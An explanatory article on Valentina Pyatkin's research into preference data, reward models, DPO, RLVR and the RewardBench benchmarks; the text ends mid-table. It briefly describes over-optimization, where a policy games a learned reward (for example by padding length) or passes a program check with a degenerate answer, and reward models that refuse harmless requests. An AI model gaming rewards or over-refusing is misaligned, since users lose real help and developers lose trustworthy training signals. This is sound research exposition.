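# Valentina Pyatkin on preference data, reward models and open RLHF

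## Valentina Pyatkin's work and the basics of learning from preferences

Valentina Pyatkin is a computer scientist who works on post-training, the stage at which developers turn a language model that only predicts text into one that follows instructions and behaves as they want. She earned her doctorate at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where she studied discourse (how the parts of a text relate to one another) and meaning that speakers leave implicit. She then became a postdoctoral researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle and at the University of Washington, according to *Valentina Pyatkin*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, a funder that gave her an award in 2022. Her undated talk abstract, *From Instructions to Interaction*, also lists a part-time affiliation with the ETH AI Center in Zurich, where she works on post-training for the Swiss AI Initiative.

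Pyatkin's current position is unclear, including whether she has left Ai2. In January 2026, her personal page listed her as looking for a faculty position, though the newest item there was from March 2025. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the October 2026 technical report on an open Swiss language model, lists her in the core team with ETH Zurich as her only affiliation.

Nearly all her papers have several authors, often a dozen or more, so their findings are the work of whole teams. She speaks for herself mainly in her talk abstracts.

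### From vague requests to checkable ones

Pyatkin organizes her talks around a spectrum from underspecification to full specification, which she described in *Training Precise Language Models for Imprecise Humans*, a talk at the University of California, Irvine (Pyatkin, 2025). A request is underspecified when it leaves out information needed to decide which answer is better. For example, when the request is for a short poem about a goldfish, one reader wants rhyme and another prefers a haiku, and nothing in the request shows which is better. Developers can't write down a rule for the better poem, so they collect people's choices between poems and train on those.

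For requests at the other end, a program can check whether an answer complies. Pyatkin gives two examples in *Precise Language Models for Imprecise Humans*, the abstract of a seminar at the University of Milano-Bicocca: answer only with yes or no, and mention the word "abrakadabra" at least three times. Either can be checked with a few lines of code. Many real requests combine both kinds. If someone wants the moon landing explained to a six-year-old in under fifty words, a program can count the words, but it can't tell whether a six-year-old would understand the explanation.

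When a request is vague and the answer matters a lot, Pyatkin argues that the model needs more context, and suggests training it to ask clarifying questions. For precise requests, she suggests training the model directly against the program that checks its answers. The sections below also go from vague to precise, starting with preference data, then reward models, then rewards that a program computes.

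### What a model learns from examples

After its first training, a language model does little more than continue text. Nathan Lambert, Pyatkin's co-author on much of the work below, illustrates how post-training changes this in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). He compares two models' responses to an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The raw model, Llama 3.1 405B, filled in George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

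Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step towards the second kind of behaviour. Developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to imitate the answers. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, training raises the probability that the model assigns to that token, given everything before it. This works well enough to get a model that answers questions, but someone has to supply the good answers, and the examples don't show what a worse answer looks like.

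For many tasks, judging a result is much easier than demonstrating or defining a good one. Lambert gives the example of a simulated backflip, where almost anyone can tell which of two attempts is better, even though almost nobody could write the formula for a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this by training a model towards answers that people are predicted to prefer. No person reads the answers while this training runs, so a second model predicts those preferences.

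Researchers had used human feedback to train simpler agents since at least 2008, and language models since 2019. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) made it standard to start with SFT, then train a model of people's preferences, and then use reinforcement learning against that model.

### From a pair of answers to a score

Learning from preferences starts with a comparison between answers to the same prompt. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One answer describes the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing. The other says that people built a special rocket, walked around on the moon and came home safely. An annotator picks the second. The dataset records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but usually not why the annotator made that choice or how close it was.

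Much of the feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) now comes from other models. According to the slides for the RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, the Tülu 3 recipe uses a pool of 22 models to answer each prompt and GPT-4o to judge the answers. The best answer becomes the chosen one, and a lower-quality answer becomes the rejected one. This makes large datasets cheap to build. Lambert puts InstructGPT's preference data at roughly 100,000 examples and Tülu 3's at roughly a million.

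The next step turns these pairs into a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Nobody ever told the annotators to give numbers, so something has to connect scores to choices. That is the job of the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen answer (the winner), $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser) and $r$ for the score. Then

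$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

Say the reward model gives the rocket answer a 2 and the Apollo answer a 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that an annotator prefers the rocket answer.

Training compares that prediction with what the annotator did. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

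$$L = -\log P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l)$$

Here the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the annotator had picked the Apollo answer, to which the model gave a probability of only 0.27, the loss would have been 1.31. A reward model that scores both answers equally has a loss of 0.69 either way. Over many thousands of pairs, training adjusts the reward model so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones. The adjustments are largest for pairs that the model gets wrong. Once a chosen answer leads by 3 points, its predicted probability is 0.95, and increasing the lead barely lowers the loss.

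The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. Since annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the data don't determine how a score on one prompt relates to a score on another. The formula also assumes that one number per answer is enough to represent what people want. Pyatkin proposed alternatives to the Bradley-Terry reward model for cases where people want different things.

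### Training the policy against the score

The next step is to train the language model itself, which is called the policy to distinguish it from the reward model. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each whole answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

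Left alone, this loop would chase the score wherever it led. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it stood after SFT. The policy $\pi$ should maximize

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

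A low $\beta$ can turn a mild predicted preference into near certainty. Suppose only the two moon answers exist, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. With scores of 2 and 1 and $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the rocket answer a probability of 73 percent. At $\beta = 0.5$ the probability is 88 percent, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is more than 99.99 percent.

InstructGPT updated the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each step. PPO compares each token's probability under the updated policy with its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and gives no extra credit for raising it beyond a cap, commonly 20 percent. Many small steps can still take the policy far from where it started, so the penalty described above is needed as well.

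Both are needed because the reward is a learned stand-in for what people want. Over-optimization means raising the reward score so far that the behaviour it stood for gets worse. For example, annotators might usually pick the longer of two answers because, in those pairs, it happened to contain more useful detail. The reward model then learns to give points for length. Early in training, the policy's answers grow from a sentence to a paragraph and improve. The score keeps rising even when they later grow to a page of repetition.

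The score doesn't show when the answers started getting worse, so somebody has to read them or run a separate test. A higher $\beta$ helps, but it limits good changes as well as bad ones. Lambert lists over-optimization as the primary challenge of RLHF. It is a good reason to test reward models before training with them, and Pyatkin and her co-authors built RewardBench for that purpose.

### Skipping the reward model

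Running PPO takes a lot of machinery: a policy, a reference model and a reward model, with the policy writing new answers all the time. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their starting point was the objective above, reward minus penalty. Its best solution has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. (This is how one gets the 73 and 88 percent in the toy case.) Read backwards, the same relation gives the reward in terms of the policy. Up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, the reward of an answer equals

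$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the implicit reward, which is high when the policy is more likely than the reference model to give the answer. The leftover constant is awkward to compute, but it cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. DPO replaces the reward model's scores with implicit rewards, keeps the same loss, and adjusts the policy directly.

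When training begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the rocket answer and halves that of the Apollo answer. The implicit rewards become about 0.35 and −0.35, the predicted preference for the rocket answer rises to two thirds, and the loss falls to 0.41.

Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood drops faster. DPO learns from the same choices as a reward model would, so it inherits any flaws in them. Lambert, who used DPO for several open models, including the Tülu series, calls it far simpler and far cheaper to run, and estimates that it reaches about 80 percent or more of the final performance.

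### Replacing the score with a check

At the fully specified end of Pyatkin's spectrum, training doesn't require predicting what anyone would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the policy still writes answers and training still reinforces the good ones, but a program decides which are good. It compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and it runs tests on code. For the "abrakadabra" request, it counts the occurrences of the word and rewards the answer if there are three or more. Lambert credits Tülu 3 with naming RLVR and DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, with popularizing it.

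The check replaces the learned reward model, so the policy can't drift towards that model's mistakes. But the check is exact only about what it tests, so an answer consisting only of "abrakadabra" three times passes. Lambert names generalization as the main difficulty with RLVR, since a model may get good at the tasks that have checks without getting better at anything else. Pyatkin and her colleagues built the IFBench benchmark to measure this for instruction following.

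In practice developers combine these methods. Pyatkin describes the Tülu pipeline as SFT, DPO and RLVR. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues ran RLVR before DPO, and they credit Pyatkin with work on both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By March 2026 Lambert saw computing effort shifting towards RLVR, and work on human preferences continuing more slowly and with less attention from the industry.

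## Preference data: what a choice records when people disagree

A preference label records that one person, on one occasion, thought one answer better than another. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that both answers in a pair can be wrong, and that a model can still learn from the comparison. When annotators mark how strongly they prefer an answer, developers usually drop that information before training. When several people label the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice.

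Suppose five people compare the two explanations of the moon landing, and three of them prefer the one about the rocket. As a majority label, this 3–2 vote looks the same as a 5–0 vote. But the two ways of storing it lead to very different scores. Let $p$ be the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the rocket answer. The loss on all five votes is

$$-3 \log p - 2 \log (1 - p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.6$. That corresponds to a gap between the two scores of $\ln(1.5)$, or about 0.41. The loss on the majority label alone is $-\log p$, which keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the gap up without limit. In practice training stops at some point, and the model has other pairs to fit, but nothing in the label pulls the gap back to 0.41.

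### Why votes split

Annotators can disagree about which of two responses is better for several reasons. One of them may have carelessly missed a mistake. The prompt may have left something out, and the annotators filled the gap differently. Or they may all have understood the request but have different tastes or values. Taking the majority's choice makes sense if the minority vote was an error, but otherwise it discards information about what people want.

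In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which of these is most common. Pyatkin is the paper's last author. The team worked with the creators of two existing datasets to release the individual votes, which had been public only in aggregated form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each labelled by four people. HelpSteer2, from the chipmaker Nvidia, has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. The team counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them had at most a slight preference. By that definition, 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 diverged.

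To find the causes, the team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three authors then labelled 50 more pairs from each. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task underspecified | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
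| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two answers were 356 and 53 words long, and annotators disagreed about which was better. Another prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer listed some, and the other said there are none. The errors category comes closest to careless labelling, though even a careful annotator can miss some errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and different readings of the prompt.

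That conclusion depends on how the authors read each pair, and they agreed only moderately about the causes (Cohen's kappa was about 0.6, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement). An obvious difference in length also doesn't prove that the annotators had settled views about length.

One way to check what a rating records is to ask the same person twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined 44 cases from PRISM, another dataset of human ratings, in which an annotator rated the same response to the same prompt twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave a response that merely repeated the prompt a 47 one time and a 1 the other. The paper classifies only one of the 44 cases as a real preference that hadn't yet settled, and 14 as preferences that the annotator constructed while answering. Because this analysis covered only inconsistent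 ratings, these figures don't show how common inconsistency is.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the team tested its models only on "much better" ones. This supports Zhang and colleagues' decision to leave out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. But some of the remaining disagreements may come from people who would have chosen differently on another day.

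Other developers treat disagreement as a defect. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on *Diverging Preferences*, describe a later Nvidia dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. For each pair, they kept the three votes that agreed most. They dropped the pair if even those were far apart, reasoning that the task was probably too subjective or the annotators had missed something. Agreement on what remained was 0.89 on a weighted version of kappa, compared with 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2 with all votes included. Stricter recruitment helped raise agreement, but the filter also removes disagreement by design. Reward models trained on this data beat the previous best by about 10 percentage points on two benchmarks. This shows that a team can do very well on standard tests without the contested pairs, but it doesn't prove that the filter helped.

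### How reward models score split pairs

Ideally, a reward model would score two answers far apart when people agree on which is better and close together when they disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on each dataset, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and tested them on held-out pairs. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed and 0.80 when they diverged. The average was 0.82 when some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. On HelpSteer2, the average was slightly lower for diverging pairs, at 0.72, than for pairs on which annotators agreed, at 0.75.

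Training on every individual vote made the MultiPref model less confident about all pairs, including those on which readers agreed. Its confidence was 0.67 on pairs with agreement and 0.66 on pairs with disagreement. The arithmetic of the 3–2 vote suggests that this training should help, but it probably applies only to pairs whose votes the model saw in training. On a new pair, the model has to predict from the text alone that readers would disagree, and these models hadn't learned to do that.

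Even a Bradley-Terry model that had learned it would be missing something. It would give a probability near 0.5 both to two answers that nobody can tell apart and to two answers that people feel strongly about in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the single score with a normal distribution, so that their model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each answer. The difference between the rewards of answers A and B then has

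$$\text{mean } \mu_A - \mu_B, \qquad \text{variance } \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A \sigma_B$$

where $\rho$ allows for annotators judging similar answers similarly. During training, the team set it according to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training fits the resulting probabilities to the votes that people cast.

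For example, the differences for two pairs can both have a mean of zero but have different standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68 percent of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If it is 2, the model predicts that 20 percent will call a tie and 45 percent will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two answers.

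The new model picked the preferred answer about as often as the Bradley-Terry model did, 66 percent of the time on MultiPref and 68 percent on HelpSteer2. It was better at detecting disagreement. The score for this is the chance that a model ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random pair with agreement, so guessing would score 0.5. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model scored 0.46 and the new one 0.62. On HelpSteer2, a related model that predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65, but was slightly less accurate at picking the preferred answer. A detector at this level still makes many mistakes, so it is more useful for flagging pairs for people to review than for deciding alone which ones to remove.

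In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness with many more votes per item. They collected 25 human judgments on each answer or pair of answers to open-ended requests, and compared them with ratings from 56 language models, six leading reward models and four model judges. The models' ratings correlated less well with the human average where annotators disagreed or where the answers were similarly good. Some of that drop is expected, since correlations usually shrink when the items differ less in quality, but the result still fits with *Diverging Preferences*.

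### Keeping more than one reward

Even when the score gap is right, the trained model may not preserve a split in people's preferences. In the earlier toy case with two possible answers, a gap of 0.41 and a $\beta$ of 1 give a policy that picks the rocket answer 60 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it picks that answer 98 percent of the time, so the two people who preferred the other answer almost never get it.

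In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues propose training several reward models and a separate policy for each. The share of reward models that score one answer above another should match the share of people who prefer it. For the 3–2 vote, three of five equally weighted reward models would score the rocket answer higher. A developer could then show users several answers, let them pick the policy that suits them, or choose a policy at random for each request.

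Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward models can come close to matching the vote shares of a large population, although finding a perfect match is computationally hard. They tested the idea on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Sets of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single model that always backs one answer. When the vote splits 3–2, a model that backs the majority has an error of $(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$. This comparison ignores the probabilities that a Bradley-Terry model can give, and one that gave 0.6 would have no error. The set's main advantage is therefore that it leads to several policies. It can't be used to identify which groups of people exist, because many mixtures of opinions produce the same vote shares.

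Research on individual users requires knowing who made each judgment. *PEBS* (2026) uses stable rater identifiers to correct for differences in how people use a 0–100 scale. These differences can look like disagreement even when two people rank the answers the same way.

### Models as judges and annotators

Developers often compare chatbots by asking another language model which of two answers is better. Zhang and colleagues tested such a judge on pairs where human annotators agreed and pairs where they diverged. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73 percent of the pairs with agreement and 74 percent of the diverging pairs, although a tie would often have been fairer for the diverging pairs.

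When one answer complied with a contested request and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying answer 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. When both refused, it preferred refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help over a plain statement of inability. For underspecified prompts, answers that covered several interpretations scored 8.5 out of 10 on average, while answers that asked for clarification scored 6.9.

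To see how this affects a benchmark, the team used its disagreement detector on WildBench, a set of real user requests that Pyatkin helped to build. They read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. In six others, a model asked the user for clarification, and the judge preferred another answer in five of them. The numbers are small, but they suggest that optimizing for such a benchmark would train a model not to ask clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues recommend that general benchmarks keep only prompts on which people agree. That would make the scores fairer, but the benchmarks would no longer test how models handle contested requests. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead trains judges to predict how human votes will be distributed.

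The same problem affects AI-labelled training data. *TaP* (2025) compared labels on 300 prompts and found that people agreed with one another almost 80 percent of the time, models agreed with one another more than 90 percent of the time, and people and models agreed around 80 percent of the time or more. *TaP* takes this as evidence that model labels reliably reflect human preferences. They may well reflect the majority's preferences, but when people disagree and models don't, the labels leave out the disagreement. Wang and colleagues add that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers, and that leading AI companies still hire human specialists to label data even though they have the strongest models.

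But human labels are expensive. Lambert calls a contract of about $500,000 small, and expects buyers to throw out much of the early data. *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), by Lester James Miranda, Pyatkin and colleagues, aims to use human annotators only where they help most. The team trained reward models on many mixtures of human and AI labels for MultiPref, then fitted another model to predict how well a reward model would perform based on the kinds of pairs that people labelled. A router picks the mixture with the best predicted result and sends the chosen pairs to people.

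The routed mixtures beat all-human and all-AI labels by 7 to 13 percent on RewardBench. The gain on other benchmarks was 2 to 3 percent when the reward models picked the best of several answers. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. RewardBench treats one answer in each pair as correct, so the router learns where human labels improve accuracy, which may not be where people differ most.

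### Asking for the missing context

Pyatkin said in her 2025 talk abstract that disagreements in preference data stem from underspecification. In the table above, an underspecified task explains only about a fifth of the disagreements. The two claims are compatible if "underspecified" also covers missing information about the reader, such as how much detail they want or how much physics they know. Most disagreements about style would then also count as missing context, and a model could resolve them for a particular user by asking.

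The method Pyatkin proposes for this comes from work she did before RLHF became her main subject. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to ask questions about everyday moral situations. It builds on Delphi, a model that judges whether an action is bad, okay or good. Offering someone a cup of coffee is usually fine, but offering one to a toddler isn't, so "Who did you offer it to?" is a useful question, while "When did you offer it?" probably isn't.

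The team first trained the question model on questions written by people, with five people each writing one question per situation. During reinforcement learning, a second model writes two answers to each new question, one that should strengthen the initial judgment and one that should weaken it. Another model merges each answer with the original situation, and Delphi judges both versions. The reward is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between Delphi's two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. PPO trains the question model on this reward.

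Human evaluators could think of both a strengthening and a weakening answer for 44 percent of ClarifyDelphi's questions, compared with 34 percent for a version without reinforcement learning and 37 percent for a model that always asked a why-question. Another version generated many questions and kept the one with the highest divergence. It changed Delphi's judgment more often than ClarifyDelphi did (33 percent versus 25 percent), but evaluators could think of both kinds of answer for only 35 percent of its questions. Selecting harder for Delphi's reaction produced questions that were less useful to people, a small case of over-optimization.

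One objection to clarifying questions is that they burden users. Pyatkin proposes them mainly for consequential outputs, so a model wouldn't need to ask any before writing a poem about a goldfish. A practical assistant would therefore also have to learn when not to ask. ClarifyDelphi always generates a question, for up to three turns, without deciding whether one is needed. For more than half of its questions, evaluators couldn't think of an answer that would weaken their judgment.

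*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how clarifying questions affect users in an experiment with 180 people and six everyday decisions. Participants whose assistant asked clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to miss errors in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered. This is a serious problem for Pyatkin's proposal, because users most need to check the answer in the cases where it matters most.

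Context also can't settle a conflict of values. Finding out that the dog bit a child won't make everyone agree about hitting it. ClarifyDelphi can show that a judgment depends on a missing fact, but the judgment still comes from Delphi. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their data mostly reflect the views of people in the United States. Halpern and colleagues write that on highly contested issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than matching the public's vote shares, though even neutral wording can be biased. The developer still has to choose a policy. Zhang and colleagues give the example of refusing whenever any user thinks the model should, which is consistent but gives the most cautious user a veto.

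## Reward models: what RewardBench and its successor measure

People may call a reward model good because it agrees with people's choices, picks the verifiably better answer, or trains a better policy. A model can do well at one of these and badly at another. When readers split 3–2 over two explanations of the moon landing, for example, neither may be verifiably better. And a reward model that ranks finished answers well may still train a policy badly, because the policy's answers keep changing during training.

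It is hard to get reward models to agree closely with people. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The best model matched only 67 percent of the votes, even with ties excluded. RewardBench instead mostly tests whether a reward model picks the verifiably better answer.

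### How RewardBench works

Before RewardBench, developers usually tested reward models on held-out parts of older preference datasets. Disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on some of these to between 60 and 70 percent. For *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) wanted pairs of answers in which one was worse for a clear reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact. They collected 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four sections: Chat, Chat Hard (trick questions and subtly wrong answers), Safety, and Reasoning (mathematics and code). A fifth section contains the older test sets.

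Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the larger of two numbers. The chosen answer is correct, and the rejected answer is identical except for one reversed symbol, so it returns the smaller number. The reward model scores each answer separately. If it gives the correct code 2.1 and the buggy code 1.9, it gets the item right, and the size of the gap doesn't matter. Random guessing would get half the items right.

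The final score is an average of the five sections. The older sets count half, because their labels are noisy and their tasks loosely defined. For ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the leading open model in the paper, this gives

$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = 89.0$$

The section scores are more informative than the total. The safety section, for example, includes both requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. ArmoRM handled both kinds well. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored the refusal higher for 93 percent of the dangerous requests, but it scored the helpful answer higher for only 42 percent of the harmless ones. UltraRM-13B had the opposite problem, scoring the correct response higher for 18 percent of the dangerous requests and 95 percent of the harmless ones. A policy trained against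 either model could learn to make the same mistakes.

Some Chat Hard items pair a good answer with a fluent answer to a slightly different question. Starling-RM-34B got 91 percent of ordinary pairs from the same source right, but only 31 percent of these. That is worse than guessing, so something about the wrong answers must have raised their scores. ArmoRM got 68 percent of these pairs right.

RewardBench also covers models trained with DPO, whose implicit reward can rank answers. Tülu 2 DPO 70B scored 76.1 overall but only 52.8 on the older test sets, where leading classifiers (reward models with a trained score output) reached about 75. Some classifiers had an advantage because they had trained on other parts of the same datasets, but Starling-RM-34B had not and still scored 71.4. DPO's implicit reward seems to generalize less well to unfamiliar human choices, although Lambert and colleagues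 also suspected problems with the older sets themselves.

### Does a better score train a better policy?

*RewardBench* offered no evidence on this question and called gathering it the crucial next step. Pyatkin and other RewardBench co-authors soon took part in a broader study of what makes preference training work, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The team started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, changed one ingredient at a time, and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

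| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 56.8 |
| DPO on the best preference dataset | 61.0 |
| PPO on the same data, 13B reward model | 62.2 |
| PPO with a 70B reward model | 62.8 |
| The same, with more mathematics and coding prompts | 62.4 |

The choice of data mattered most. DPO produced average scores from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which a language model rates several aspects of each answer separately. The worst was a set of Chatbot Arena votes from 2024, which lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1 even though the votes recorded people's real choices.

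The algorithm mattered less, with PPO beating DPO by an average of 0.7 points across five datasets. The larger reward model raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 53 to 58 percent but barely changed the other results. Extra prompts helped only when they closely matched the target task. The best policy reached 62 percent on the same mathematics benchmark when the prompts came from that benchmark's training set.

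RewardBench scores predicted these results poorly. A 13B reward model that scored 79.8 on RewardBench trained a policy that averaged 61.6, while one that scored 61.0 trained a policy that averaged 62.2. This comparison covers only four reward models, whose policies differed by at most 1.2 points. It suggests that a large gain on the benchmark can bring no gain in training, but it is weaker evidence that a high score does harm.

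Frick and colleagues went further and had users judge the trained policies. Nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores each ranked 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The team used the resulting pairs to train a separate copy of Llama for each reward model with DPO. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the policies' answers. Four of the nine policies rated no higher than the original Llama. Among these reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies that users rated lower.

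The team proposed a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which combines Chatbot Arena votes with tasks whose answers a program can check. Its scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the user ratings. That figure is probably too high, because the team compared many metrics on the same nine models and some would have correlated well by luck. Most of the training prompts, the benchmark's votes and the final ratings also came from Chatbot Arena. Since all nine reward models were near the top of RewardBench, the experiment can't show whether RewardBench separates good models from bad ones. Frick and colleagues caution that they tested only DPO and one base model.

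### What RewardBench 2 changes

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder test than the first RewardBench, and checked it against actual uses of reward models. About 70 percent of its 1,865 prompts come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, whereas the first RewardBench reused prompts from existing benchmarks. In five of the six domains, the reward model must score the one right answer above all three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed only 25 percent of the time.

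| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must do | How the team established the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoid answers with factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Find the answer that obeys an exact constraint | A program checked the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Find the correct solution | Majority vote of models, then a manual check |
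| Safety | 450 | Comply or refuse as appropriate | Written criteria, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Find the answer to the question asked | Wrong answers came from altered prompts |
| Ties | 102 | Treat equally correct answers alike | Manual check |

One mathematics item is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right answer is that it is acute and scalene. A wrong answer goes through the problem step by step and includes the claim that 80° is greater than 90°. One instruction-following item requires an emoji at the end of every sentence. The constraints in this domain come from the same collection as those in IFBench. All four answers to each prompt in this domain come from the same model, so that differences in general quality don't decide the outcome.

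Ties covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Every right answer must score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong must exceed the spread among the right answers. Scores of 5.0 for red, 4.7 for green and 2.0 for brown pass both tests. Scores of 9.0, 4.0 and 3.0 pass only the first test, and a policy trained on them would learn to say "red" almost every time.

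The team left out safety categories where people disagree about how a model should behave, including underspecified requests. But some of the remaining items are debatable. One treats refusal as the only right answer to someone who wants to build a homemade tattoo gun, though some people would surely prefer instructions with hygiene advice.

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to beat three wrong answers instead of one. If a model wins each comparison 94 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it beats all three only 83 percent of the time ($0.94^3$). Its errors probably overlap, which would make this effect smaller. The rest comes from harder material. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 94.3 on the first benchmark and 75.3 on the second, with only 37.5 on precise instruction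 following.

### Why a top-ranked model can train a worse policy

A reward model can improve a policy's answers without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. They used a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less.

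PPO gave a different result. The team trained the same Tülu policy, which started at an average of 54.1 on nine tasks, against 17 reward models. Six of them show the pattern:

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tülu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tülu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
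| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
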